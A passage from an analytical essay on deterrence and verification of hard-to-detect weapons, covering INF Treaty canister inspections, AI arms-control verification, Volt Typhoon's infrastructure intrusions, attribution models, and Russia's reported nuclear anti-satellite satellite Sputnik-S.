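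Satellite weapons became harder to distinguish from peaceful spacecraft once spacecraft could dock with one another, because a repair craft could also serve as a weapon. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that a ban on anti-satellite weapons include the American Space Shuttle. They could at least see the Shuttle, but it can be even harder to identify what a closed satellite carries.

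Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to remain in the dead zone. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a state that let inspectors read the code might expose its other military systems and its companies' products. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the opposite view of a state project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks). They argue that the project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so rivals could verify an agreement not to start one.

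These views are partly compatible because they concern different stages. A rival might notice an enormous project under construction and still be unable to tell whether a finished model was planning deliveries or air strikes. Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker if a company builds superintelligence by improving the models it already sells, since the project would then look like ordinary business. Some proposals would have inspectors check the computing hardware instead of the code.

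### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a range of 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. Because the SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a mobile launcher, American negotiators worried that some of the canisters might conceal SS-20s. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one, a difference that inspectors could detect by measurement.

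Nuclear warheads give off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured both kinds of missile at Soviet bases, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits, inspectors took readings outside each canister and compared them with the benchmark. They accepted the missile as a permitted one if the difference was no more than 50%; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, regardless of the readings.

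The random check guarded against tricks such as disguising an SS-20's neutrons. If one of nine canisters at a base had held a disguised SS-20, a single visit would have had only an 11% chance of finding it, but six visits would have had a 51% chance. The procedure also kept false accusations rare, because an odd reading led only to a look inside the canister.

Just as importantly, the neutron measurement revealed little else. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but withdrew the idea when officials considered what Soviet inspectors would see in American factories. It settled for continuous access to a single missile plant, with a neutron detector that could identify a banned missile on its way out without revealing how the permitted ones worked. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how Americans moved to the Soviet plant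 at Votkinsk and thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah, where they checked every vehicle leaving the Hercules plant that was long enough to hold a banned missile. Sandia National Laboratories designed the detector, and inspectors later used it for two more nuclear treaties, according to Sandia Lab News.

The inspectors deserve only part of the credit for the good record of these inspections. The Los Angeles Times piece argued that the Soviet Union had essentially no motive to cheat on this treaty. The inspections ended in 2001, and the later dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was about its range, which nobody can measure through a canister. In December 2018 Russia refused to let American inspectors see the missile (The Moscow Times, 2018). The following month Russia showed journalists a canister and a launcher, but the display did not show how far the missile could fly.

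Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. AI has no measurement equivalent to a neutron count, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about a model's dangers that all their colleagues would accept.

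### Code hidden in infrastructure

A state can deploy a cyber weapon by secretly placing malicious code in a rival's power or water systems, ready for use in a crisis. Unlike a missile, this weapon sits on the victim's own territory, so the victim can search for it without the rival's permission. But the victim has to search the networks of thousands of companies and local utilities, many of which have few security staff. When it finds an intruder, it can't easily tell whether the intruder is preparing sabotage or spying, because access gained for one purpose may later serve the other. Agreed inspections would not help much, since a state that showed inspectors its hidden code would reveal to its rival what to remove.

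When President Joe Biden met Vladimir Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021, he gave him a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he said should be off limits to attack. A month earlier, criminals whom American officials believed to be in Russia had caused the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. Biden told reporters that if Russia broke such basic norms, the United States would respond with its own cyber capabilities. UN members had already endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure, and Biden's warning added a threat of retaliation.

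The trigger was very broad, since the 16 sectors that American policy treats as critical infrastructure include farms, hotels and shopping centres. But it did not cover deployment, because Biden ruled out attacks on these sectors without saying what would happen if Russia installed code in them and waited.

The warning's effect is hard to judge. Russia arrested several alleged members of a ransomware group in January 2022, but its invasion of Ukraine ended this cooperation a month later. No large Russian attack on American infrastructure has become public since, though Russia may simply have wanted to avoid a wider war. In January 2024 somebody tampered with the water system in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a tank overflow. A group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility. Mandiant, a security company, linked the group to a Russian military intelligence unit but could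 not confirm who had carried out the intrusion. The American government imposed sanctions on two of the group's members, a much weaker response than Biden's warning had suggested.

China's intrusions are closer to a deployment. In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies exposed Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The following February, American agencies said the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis and had kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. In the earlier example of a repeated game, restraint could survive a delay of about six years, and detection alone would have taken most of that time.

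China denied responsibility. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a private meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials made remarks that the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan.

Exposure did not stop the intrusions. When the FBI disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's covert networks in December 2023, the group was already building another, which it used more heavily after the takedown, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026). Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described the second network in October 2026, by which time it had notified hundreds of victims. Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, and the group concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas.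 According to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), Lumen took this as preparation to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Lumen's lead researcher warned that the findings were not a complete count.

There is also some evidence of the group's purpose. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, said in early 2026 that a group closely matching Volt Typhoon had kept embedding itself in American utilities during 2025. According to SoylentNews (2026), Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said the group took nothing useful as intellectual property and that what it learned was useful only for causing disruption or destruction. Dragos sells protection against such groups, and armed forces study many targets they never attack, but the American government has reached the same conclusion.

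Official warnings continued in 2026. In April, American and British agencies advised organizations on how to defend themselves against Volt Typhoon and a similar group (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*). In October, Chris Butera, a senior official at the American cybersecurity agency CISA, said that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing" (ExecutiveGov, *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*).

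The United States now has less trouble identifying the culprit in a cyberattack than deciding how to respond. In August 2026 the FBI publicly tied another hacking group to the Chinese state, partly through payments from China's Ministry of State Security to a private company. The group's infrastructure had been in use since at least 2018, according to The Whistler's *US Accuses China-Linked Hackers Of Breaching Federal, Military Networks* (2026). The United States responded by seizing three internet domains.

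Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that Washington lacks a credible deterrent that would change Beijing's calculations, according to the news site Arab 48 (2026). He adds that Trump undermined any deterrent message by treating the two countries' hacking as equivalent. In May 2026 Trump told reporters that the United States did a great deal to China that China did not know about. The remark also weakens any threat to respond in kind, because if Chinese leaders assume that American code is already in their networks, they will not expect to avoid it by removing Chinese code from American networks.

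American officials have exposed Volt Typhoon, protested, and disrupted its equipment, but they have not publicly set a clear penalty for leaving the code in place. The case is therefore good evidence that exposure alone does not reverse such a deployment, but much weaker evidence about what a firm commitment to retaliate would do.

### Hiding behind the likeliest suspect

Attribution is harder when several states could be responsible. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, one of several potential attackers may get a chance to strike. The defender then sees imperfect evidence, such as the style of the code, and retaliates against a state if it is confident enough that the state is guilty. Its confidence depends on the evidence and on how often it expects each state to attack.

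If the evidence fits two states equally well, but one attacks four times as often as the other, there is an 80% chance that the more frequent attacker is responsible. A defender that requires 75% confidence will punish that state for every such attack, including those the other state carried out. The other state is never punished for these attacks, so it has less reason to hold back. In the model, one state's aggression therefore makes all the others more aggressive. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the United States always retaliated first against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

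A state can also try to get another state blamed for its attack. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and tried to make the attack look North Korean. North Korea was a plausible suspect because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. The model predicts that states will most often imitate rivals that are aggressive and easy to identify.

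Better detection can make matters worse. In one of the paper's invented examples, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. All the Israeli attacks it detects look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects look Israeli half the time and Saudi the other half. Given how often each country attacks, an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, and an attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases and deters some attacks by each country.

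Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who is behind an attack that looks Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. This makes it more likely that an attack that looks Israeli is really Saudi, so Iran's confidence that such attacks are Israeli also falls below 75%. Iran stops retaliating altogether, and both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

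Seeking certainty can also backfire, even with a single suspect. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea only when it is at least half sure that an apparent attack is real, and then discovers a snippet of code that appears in some North Korean attacks and nowhere else. Finding the snippet proves that an attack is real, but when it is missing, American officials are more inclined to suspect a false alarm and retaliate less often than before the discovery. In the paper's example, North Korea's chance of attacking rises from a quarter to a third.

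In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks by states that the defender can reliably identify. A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to how it will retaliate. In some cases it should promise more retaliation than it would later want to carry out, but it may do best to promise less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should direct the extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones.

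Baliga and colleagues also find that adding a milder penalty to the available responses can weaken deterrence, because a government that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. Penalties that a government can lift are often mild, so their advantage has to be weighed against this drawback.

In the model, the defender gains by retaliating once it knows who is guilty. This is doubtful when a rival has installed a weapon but not used it, as in the example of Norland's ports. The model also fits Volt Typhoon poorly, because American officials are confident about who is responsible. It fits better where several states could have laid the same device on the same stretch of seabed. If Norland has promised to close its ports to Vesk whenever a cable cutter appears, a rival of Vesk that can also build cutters has a reason to lay one.

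## The reported Russian nuclear weapon for orbit

If Russia put a nuclear weapon in orbit, other governments would soon know the satellite was Russian, because they can trace a launch to its site, but they would find it much harder to prove what the satellite carried. American officials have warned of such a weapon since 2024, and in November 2026 German journalists reported that Russia might launch one within weeks. It is less clear how Western governments have threatened to respond.

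### From Kosmos-2553 to Sputnik-S

Russia launched a satellite called Kosmos-2553 in February 2022, nineteen days before it invaded Ukraine. Its official purpose is to test how equipment works under exposure to radiation and charged particles, according to Origo's *Már decemberben atomfegyvert juttathat Oroszország a világűrbe* (2026). American officials dismissed this explanation. They said the satellite was unarmed but testing the non-nuclear parts of a weapon that would destroy satellites with a nuclear explosion, as The Daily Beast's *Russia Made Alarming Spacecraft Launch Before Ukraine Invasion* reported. SWP (2025), a German research institute, also considers Kosmos-2553 unarmed. It mentions American press reports of a dummy warhead on board, which would be hard to reconcile with a scientific mission.

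The satellite's orbit fits both explanations. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, places it close to a natural belt of radiation, at the outer edge of low Earth orbit, the region up to 2,000 kilometres high where most satellites fly. A weapon might have to wait in orbit for years, so its designers would want to know how electronics survive the radiation, but the designers of an ordinary satellite might want to know this too. Stein, who heads the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, says Kosmos-2553 appears to have failed.

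The public learned of the American suspicions on 14 February 2024, when the chairman of the House intelligence committee asked President Biden to declassify a report on a "serious national security threat". The White House then indirectly confirmed that the threat was a new anti-satellite weapon, according to PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*. Shephard Media's *Why the US would struggle to overcome Russia's nuclear anti-satellite weapon* reported that White House spokesman John Kirby called the project "troubling" but saw "no immediate threat to anyone's safety". Putin replied that Russia had always been "categorically against" deploying nuclear weapons in space. Two months later, Russia vetoed a UN resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on deploying them there.

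In October 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said, based on information up to July, that Russia was still developing the satellite. According to UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing nuclear weapons satellite*, the DIA warned that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites, and that there would be almost no effective countermeasure once it was in orbit.

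On 23 November the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that Russia had built the satellite, called Sputnik-S, several years earlier and was keeping it near Moscow. In early November NATO countries had exchanged warnings that Russia could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027. Interfax-Ukraine reported that the German military's space command thought a launch was possible in December. FPRI's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as an operational version of Kosmos-2553.

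The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "part of a propaganda campaign" and said that Russia's activities in space were peaceful. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that he had not seen the reports, but that they were hard to take seriously because they relied on so many alleged possibilities and unknown sources.

Reports differ on how much Western intelligence services know. The Straits Times' *NATO believes Russia is ready to launch nuclear-armed satellite* (2026) says the services have concluded that Russia plans a launch in 2026. UNN's *Russia may deploy nuclear weapons in space* (2026) says the intelligence concerns Russia's readiness and that nobody has confirmed a decision. Pavel Podvig, an arms control researcher at the United Nations, considers a launch extremely unlikely, according to Cooperativa's *Inteligencia occidental alerta sobre posible despliegue de un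 arma nuclear rusa* (2026). If the satellite has been ready for years, its readiness alone is weak evidence that Russia is about to launch it. The years in storage are also weak evidence that deterrence has worked, since Russia may be saving the weapon for a war.

Sputnik-S had apparently not been launched by 4 December 2026, when Vesti.bg's *Кремъл готви ядрен сателит за изстрелване до 60 дни* (2026) still described a launch as a possibility. The day before, there had been a brief scare when a Soyuz rocket took off from Plesetsk in northern Russia, carrying what the defence ministry described as its own spacecraft, according to TASS's *Soyuz-2.1b launch vehicle successfully blasts off from Plesetsk spaceport*. The ministry did not reveal the number, type or purpose of the spacecraft, and it illustrated the announcement with footage of an earlier launch, as Actualno's *Тайна военна мисия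 в Космоса* (2026) noted. For a few hours, the public had no way to tell what the rocket had carried. Later that day a Russian company, Bureau 1440, said it was the third batch of the company's satellites, which provide internet access like those of the American Starlink network, according to Sputnik's *Russia Launches 3rd Group of Bureau 1440 Satellites Into Orbit* (2026).

### What an explosion in orbit would do

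Space has no air to carry a blast, so a nuclear explosion there does most of its damage through radiation, in two stages. The explosion first emits a burst of X-rays, which can ruin the electronics of any satellite that is near enough and not hidden behind the Earth. Then the radioactive debris gives off electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of them in an artificial radiation belt. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, and each pass through the belt adds to their radiation dose until their electronics fail.

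The best evidence for the second stage is Starfish Prime, a test on 9 July 1962 in which the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. According to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026), the test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit or launched in the following weeks. The explosion also put out hundreds of street lights in Hawaii, and some of the electrons remained trapped for years.

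More than 13,000 satellites are now in low Earth orbit. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a one-megaton explosion 500 kilometres above the South Atlantic. X-rays disabled only the 2.9% of satellites within about 2,400 kilometres of the explosion. The radiation belt then raised the total to 25% after one day, 78% after three days and 98% after a week. Disabled satellites cannot avoid each other, so the simulation also produced about 19 collisions in the first year, compared with one in a normal year.

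Other estimates are lower. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, expects about a third of the satellites in low orbit to fail within hours or days and the rest over the following months. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, cites 20%. Dagens PS's *Ryssland kan placera kärnvapen i rymden* traces the 20% figure to a 2025 study by RAND, which looked at an explosion of 110 kilotons at a height of 400 kilometres.

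| Estimate | Explosion | Share of low-orbit satellites | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, cited by RUSI | 110 kilotons at 400 km | About 20% in jeopardy | At once |
| Whiting | Not stated | About a third, then the rest | Hours or days, then months |
| Petersen and colleagues | 1 megaton at 500 km | 3%, then 98% | At once, then within a week |
| Petersen and colleagues | 100 kilotons at 500 km | 90% | About a month |

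RAND estimates that an explosion would put 20% of satellites at immediate risk, while Petersen and colleagues estimate that one nine times as powerful would disable only 3% at once. The two studies count different things. RAND's figure seems to include every satellite with a direct view of the explosion, because HS Today's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosion Could Disable 20% of LEO Satellites* reports RAND's finding that a larger explosion would expose the same number of satellites to more intense radiation. Satellites at 550 kilometres would have a direct view of an explosion at 400 kilometres from up to about 5,000 kilometres away, roughly twice the distance at which Petersen and colleagues count a satellite as destroyed. The 20% also excludes damage from the radiation belt, which RAND warned could disable another large share of satellites later.

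Whiting's figure includes the belt's effects, and losing a third of satellites within "hours or days" is close to what Petersen and colleagues find between the first and third day. They disagree about whether the remaining satellites last for days or months, which depends on the size of the explosion and how much radiation a satellite can survive. At 100 kilotons, Petersen and colleagues' results are closer to Whiting's. At 10 kilotons, 92% of satellites fail within a year if they can withstand a dose of 40 kilorads, but only 19% fail if they can withstand 120.

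The belt's strength and duration also depend on where the weapon explodes. Petersen and colleagues chose the South Atlantic because explosions there produce some of the strongest belts. After an identical explosion over parts of the Indian Ocean or Indonesia, the drifting electrons would dip into the atmosphere and disappear, leaving no lasting belt.

The 98% figure is therefore close to a worst case for one megaton, and it may overstate the loss of military satellites. Petersen and colleagues assumed that 90% of satellites are civilian and can withstand 10 kilorads, while the other 10% are military and can withstand 300. But they simulated every satellite with a tolerance of 40 kilorads, roughly the average. Military satellites that could withstand 300 would last longer than the simulation suggests, and civilian ones would fail sooner.

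Nobody outside Russia has published the yield of Sputnik-S or the height at which it would explode. If it exploded at the altitude of Kosmos-2553, at the edge of low orbit, it would be far above the explosions in either study. The DIA says such a weapon could also threaten navigation and communications satellites in higher orbits.

### What Russia would gain

Stein attributes Russia's interest to the growth of American satellite networks. During the Cold War the United States had a few expensive satellites, which the Soviet Union could plan to destroy one at a time. Starlink, which the Ukrainian army relies on, has thousands, and its owner can replace individual losses quickly. The Trump administration also plans to put missile interceptors in orbit as part of its Golden Dome defence system. Russian planners fear that the system could weaken their nuclear deterrent, as Soviet planners feared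 Reagan's missile defence programme would. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable thousands of satellites at once.

Much of Stein's evidence comes from *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with the Russian defence ministry. Articles in the journal call commercial satellites legitimate targets, but the countermeasures Stein summarizes in most detail are lasers, precision weapons, clouds of interference and jamming satellites. The link to nuclear weapons is Stein's inference.

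Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI argues that Russia has reason to deploy such a weapon in a paper of October 2026, which The Vanguard USA summarizes. Russia fears that the United States could destroy much of its arsenal in a first strike and shoot down what was left. It is running out of ways to hide its launchers, so Kaushal expects it to prepare to strike early, which would require disabling the satellites that support American missile defences. Russia's other weapons are poorly suited to this. Its Peresvet laser can probably only dazzle a satellite temporarily. Satellites built for jamming would work well against radar but would be expensive and hard to coordinate. Russia is also unlikely to have enough Nudol interceptor missiles to destroy a large network. Kaushal concludes that there is "a strong case for Russia to eventually field space-based nuclear weapons", and considers the political consequences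 of breaking the Outer Space Treaty the main constraint.

Bleddyn Bowen, a specialist in space warfare at Durham University, doubts that putting a nuclear weapon in orbit makes military sense. Detonating it would also destroy satellites belonging to Russia and to China, Russia's most important partner. Nobody can service a warhead that has spent years in orbit, and debris or an enemy could damage it. Russia could instead keep the warhead in a silo and fire it into space when needed. Bowen thinks nuclear sabre-rattling is the most likely explanation for the reports.

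Kaushal and Bowen disagree less than it seems. Kaushal's comparison shows why Russia might want to explode a nuclear weapon in space, but a missile could carry the weapon there, as one did for Starfish Prime. A state deciding whether to deploy the weapon should compare keeping it in orbit with keeping it ready on the ground. Keeping it in orbit might save some time and make an attack harder to anticipate, but it adds much less military value than the damage estimates suggest. This should make deployment easier to deter, although preventing deployment would not remove the danger of a nuclear explosion in space.

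The main benefit of deployment may be political. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, thinks Putin chiefly wants to show that nobody can stop him from raising the stakes. On this view, reported in Focus's *Россия вывела из хранилища спутник с ядерным оружием* (2026), Putin would win just by deploying the weapon unpunished. If Swope is right, retaliation would punish Russia and also stop Putin from showing that he can act with impunity.

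### What the West has threatened

Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, was in Berlin with Chancellor Merz on the day the German reports appeared. Rutte said protecting NATO's territory includes protecting it from threats to space systems. Merz said the news was not new but was still shocking. Under NATO's standing policy, an attack in or from space could trigger Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all. The allies would decide case by case whether it applied, according to BNT's *Русия може да изведе ядрено оръжие в орбита* (2026).

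An attack triggers this policy. An explosion would probably qualify, since P. J. Blount, a space lawyer at Durham, says states could regard damage to their satellites as an attack (UNN's *What will happen if Putin detonates a nuclear bomb in space* (2026)). A satellite that circles the Earth without doing anything would not qualify, and none of these statements names a penalty for putting the weapon in orbit.

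If NATO did extend the policy to deployment, it would also have trouble showing that the trigger had been met. No treaty sets out how to check whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon. Western intelligence services seem to know much about Sputnik-S, including where Russia keeps it, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they know. Russia would deny that the satellite was armed, and after the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2002, many governments would want more than an American assurance. According to Cotterell, three think tanks concluded in November 2026 that verification is difficult but feasible. One suggestion is to invite inspectors before a launch, when they can still get close to the satellite.

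The response is just as uncertain. In BNT's article, a Latvian journalist predicts that the United States would want a firmer response than the European allies, and says it is unclear whether they have a common plan for responding quickly. The journalist also cites FPRI researchers who think Trump's presidency would be a good time for Russia to deploy the weapon, because Trump may be less inclined to respond firmly to Putin. Russian leaders trying to estimate q, the chance that the threatening side carries out its threat, would find support for both a high and a low estimate.

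The United States has at least disclosed that it has a weapon in orbit. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said so in September 2026 but did not reveal what the weapon could do, according to myportal.gr's *Η Ρωσία θα εκτοξεύσει πυρηνικό όπλο στο διάστημα* (2026). This was the first public confirmation of such a deployment, and its declared purpose was deterrence. A secret capability can worry a rival, but the rival cannot tell from it what would provoke its use. The disclosure may also help Russia politically, because Putin was already claiming in 2024 that Russia did in space only what other countries did. A conventional American weapon would be legal, however, since the treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

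Responding in kind would be a poor choice for the United States. A second nuclear weapon in low orbit would be illegal, and it would threaten mostly American satellites, since Russia has far fewer.

Andreas Kluth, a Bloomberg columnist whose argument Focus summarizes, proposes something closer to a complete retaliation commitment. Before a launch, the United States, China and India would privately warn Russia that they would isolate it completely if it deployed the weapon. They would stop buying its oil and selling it anything useful for war. This penalty would not require anyone to attack a nuclear weapon. China and India have a reason to take part, since an explosion would wreck their satellites and probably kill the crew of China's space station.

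Their participation would make a great difference. Suppose Russia would gain 10 from deploying the weapon, and the chance of a penalty is 45% (90% × 50%) if it deploys and 5% (10% × 50%) if it doesn't. If Russia would lose only 10 from new Western sanctions, because the West has already cut most of its trade with Russia, deploying raises its expected loss by 4. That is less than the gain, so Russia deploys. If losing its Chinese and Indian customers raised the loss from a penalty to 40, deploying would raise the expected loss by 16, and Russia would hold back.

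China and India probably would not give up cheap oil over a satellite that had not harmed anyone. Keeping the warning private would make it easier for Putin to comply, since he could leave Sputnik-S in storage and go on saying that he never meant to launch it. But it would also make it easier for the governments issuing the warning to drop their threat, because they would have promised nothing in public.

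Assurance is the least developed part of the Western position. Russia is already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine, and nobody has offered to ease them in return for not launching Sputnik-S. The United States also plans to put interceptors in orbit whether or not Russia holds back, and those plans are one of Russia's most likely reasons for wanting the weapon. The United States, Russia and China recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks, where they could discuss trading concessions on sanctions or interceptors for Russian restraint.

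The United States has tolerated such a deployment before. In the late 1960s, soon after signing the Outer Space Treaty, the Soviet Union introduced a missile designed to send a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit before dropping it on its target. Soviet officials argued that the treaty covered only full orbits. President Lyndon Johnson's government accepted this, Stein writes, because it wanted to preserve the treaty and considered the missile too inaccurate to threaten the American deterrent. The missile stayed in service until 1983. A Russian leader could conclude that the United States will tolerate a breach if the weapon seems unimportant, though Sputnik-S would be much harder to dismiss.

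### Whether denial would work better

In *Countering Russian escalation in space*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Klein and Starling-Daniels (2026) conclude that the United States should not rely mainly on punishment to influence Russia's leaders. They considered three scenarios: a nuclear explosion in low orbit, an anti-satellite attack that creates debris, and less aggressive action against commercial satellites. They then ranked denial first, assurance second and punishment third as ways of influencing those leaders. The ranking is a qualitative judgement, and much of it concerns attacks rather than deployments.

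Their case against punishment is mainly about American politics. They expect some policymakers to be reluctant to coerce Russia before it has attacked anyone, because of moral scruples, a habit of thinking in terms of self-defence, and their understanding of the laws of war. Acting in advance would be a political decision, and Russia could not be sure the United States would make it. They therefore recommend changing what the United States publicly says it will do. The assurance they propose is for China and India, whose leaders might then help to restrain Russia.

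The recommended denial measures include spreading satellites across different orbits, protecting them against radiation and replacing losses quickly, according to isstracker.pl's *U.S. vulnerable to Russian escalation in space, new report warns*. These are sound defenses against ordinary anti-satellite missiles.

In low orbit, resilience is a much less convincing defence against a nuclear explosion. The resulting radiation belt would affect every satellite that passes through it, so adding more satellites to the same orbits would not help. Petersen and colleagues found that tripling the satellites' tolerance of radiation postponed most failures by only days in their main case. Replacements would also fly through the belt, possibly for years. RAND found no commercially practical way to protect civilian satellites fully.

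Some measures could still reduce what Russia would gain. A belt confined to low orbit would not affect satellites in other orbits, and well-protected military satellites might keep working through the first weeks of a war. The results for 10 kilotons suggest that better protection would also help considerably against a small weapon. But Starlink and similar networks, which seem to be among the targets Russia cares about most, would remain exposed. Klein and Starling-Daniels acknowledge part of the problem, writing that a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit could alter the case for large networks there.

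### Threatening a weapon that is already in orbit

If Russia launched Sputnik-S, the task would change from deterrence to compellence. Attacking the satellite would be the most dangerous way to compel Russia, because a government that expects to lose a weapon has a reason to use it first, which strategists call the "use it or lose it" problem. Armin Fleischmann, a German general, has proposed developing weapons that could neutralize hostile satellites, partly because protecting friendly ones costs so much.

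Suppose that in a war Russia would lose 50 units if the United States destroyed the satellite, because American missile defences would keep working. If Russia exploded the weapon first, it would lose 30, counting the damage to its own satellites and the enemy's response. If an American attack would certainly succeed, Russia does better by exploding the weapon whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. Every threat to destroy the satellite, and every American spacecraft that moves towards it, raises Russia's estimate of that chance.

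The strength of this pressure depends on how much warning Russia would have. A missile fired from the ground takes minutes to arrive, and Russia may be able to set off its weapon by remote control before then. 24 Канал's *Один вибух проти тисяч супутників* (2026) gives this as one reason an interception might fail, but it also means that Russia could wait until an attack had begun. A weapon that could disable the satellite without warning would be more likely to succeed, but Russia would then have to decide earlier whether to set off its own. The American weapon already in orbit may or may not be of this kind, and Russia might have to assume that it is.

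Accidents add to the danger. Kosmos-2553 seems to have failed on its own. If an armed satellite stopped responding during a crisis, Russian commanders might suspect sabotage. Bowen also warns that another nuclear power might mistake an explosion for the start of a full nuclear attack and strike Russian territory in reply.

Stephen Blank, also of FPRI, thinks that Russia is unlikely to strike unless NATO strikes first, particularly against Russia's nuclear forces (IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026)). This is reassuring as long as no one attacks Sputnik-S, but an attack on the satellite would itself be an attack on Russia's nuclear forces.

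Sanctions would not create the same pressure, because detonating the weapon would not save Russia's oil trade. Other governments could offer to lift them once Russia had removed the satellite, and they could watch it come down. Removal would carry some risk. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in the late 1970s and scattered radioactive debris, and a warhead falling from orbit could also contaminate the ground. Before launch, Russia can comply by keeping the satellite on the ground.

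## Whether legal bans and rules of conduct restrain deployment

If Russia launched Sputnik-S with a nuclear warhead on board, it would break the Outer Space Treaty, which it has belonged to since 1967. No police force or court could enforce the treaty, but it could still matter because other governments would have a broken promise to respond to as well as a weapon they disliked.

### What a rule can do without a police force

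Suppose that before Vesk lays any devices, Norland, Vesk and five neighbours agree that none of them will place equipment within fifty kilometres of a cable if it can cut one. They set up no body to enforce this, but they agree that the ban covers repair robots with cutting arms, so Norland's ministers no longer need months to decide whether a robot is hostile. Vesk's diplomats helped write the definition, which makes it awkward for Vesk to call it unfair later.

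The agreement also makes Norland's threat easier to believe. Without it, closing the ports would leave Norland worse off by 12. But if the agreement is worth 15 to Norland, and the others would abandon it after an unpunished breach, closing the ports leaves Norland better off by 3. Norland would then retaliate even if its prime minister had not promised on television to do so. The five neighbours have a similar reason to close their own ports, but each would prefer to leave it to the others, so they will probably agree to condemn a breach long before they agree on sanctions.

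Norland has to obey the same rule, so Vesk's government loses less face by giving up the devices than it would by yielding to a threat, and it has less reason to fear being the only country without them. Most of the threats in earlier cases lacked this assurance.

The number of states that have joined an agreement shows only that they agreed to the rule, though supporters often cite it as evidence that the agreement works. Members may not follow the rule, and even those that do may not have changed their plans. A landlocked country, for example, could sign the agreement on cables and comply with it indefinitely without doing anything differently. Downs and his colleagues made the same point about undemanding treaties, and it applies to most of the rules on new weapons.

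### The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit

On 5 September 1962, the day after Kennedy's first warning about Cuba, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said in a speech in South Bend, Indiana, that either superpower could now put thermonuclear weapons in orbit, but that doing so was "just not rational military strategy", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Claims No Interest in Orbiting Thermonuclear Weapons*. The United States had no programme to do it, and Gilpatric could think of no greater stimulus to a Soviet effort than an American one. He added that the United States would take whatever steps it needed to defend itself if the Soviet Union forced it to, which was a conditional commitment with a very vague threat.

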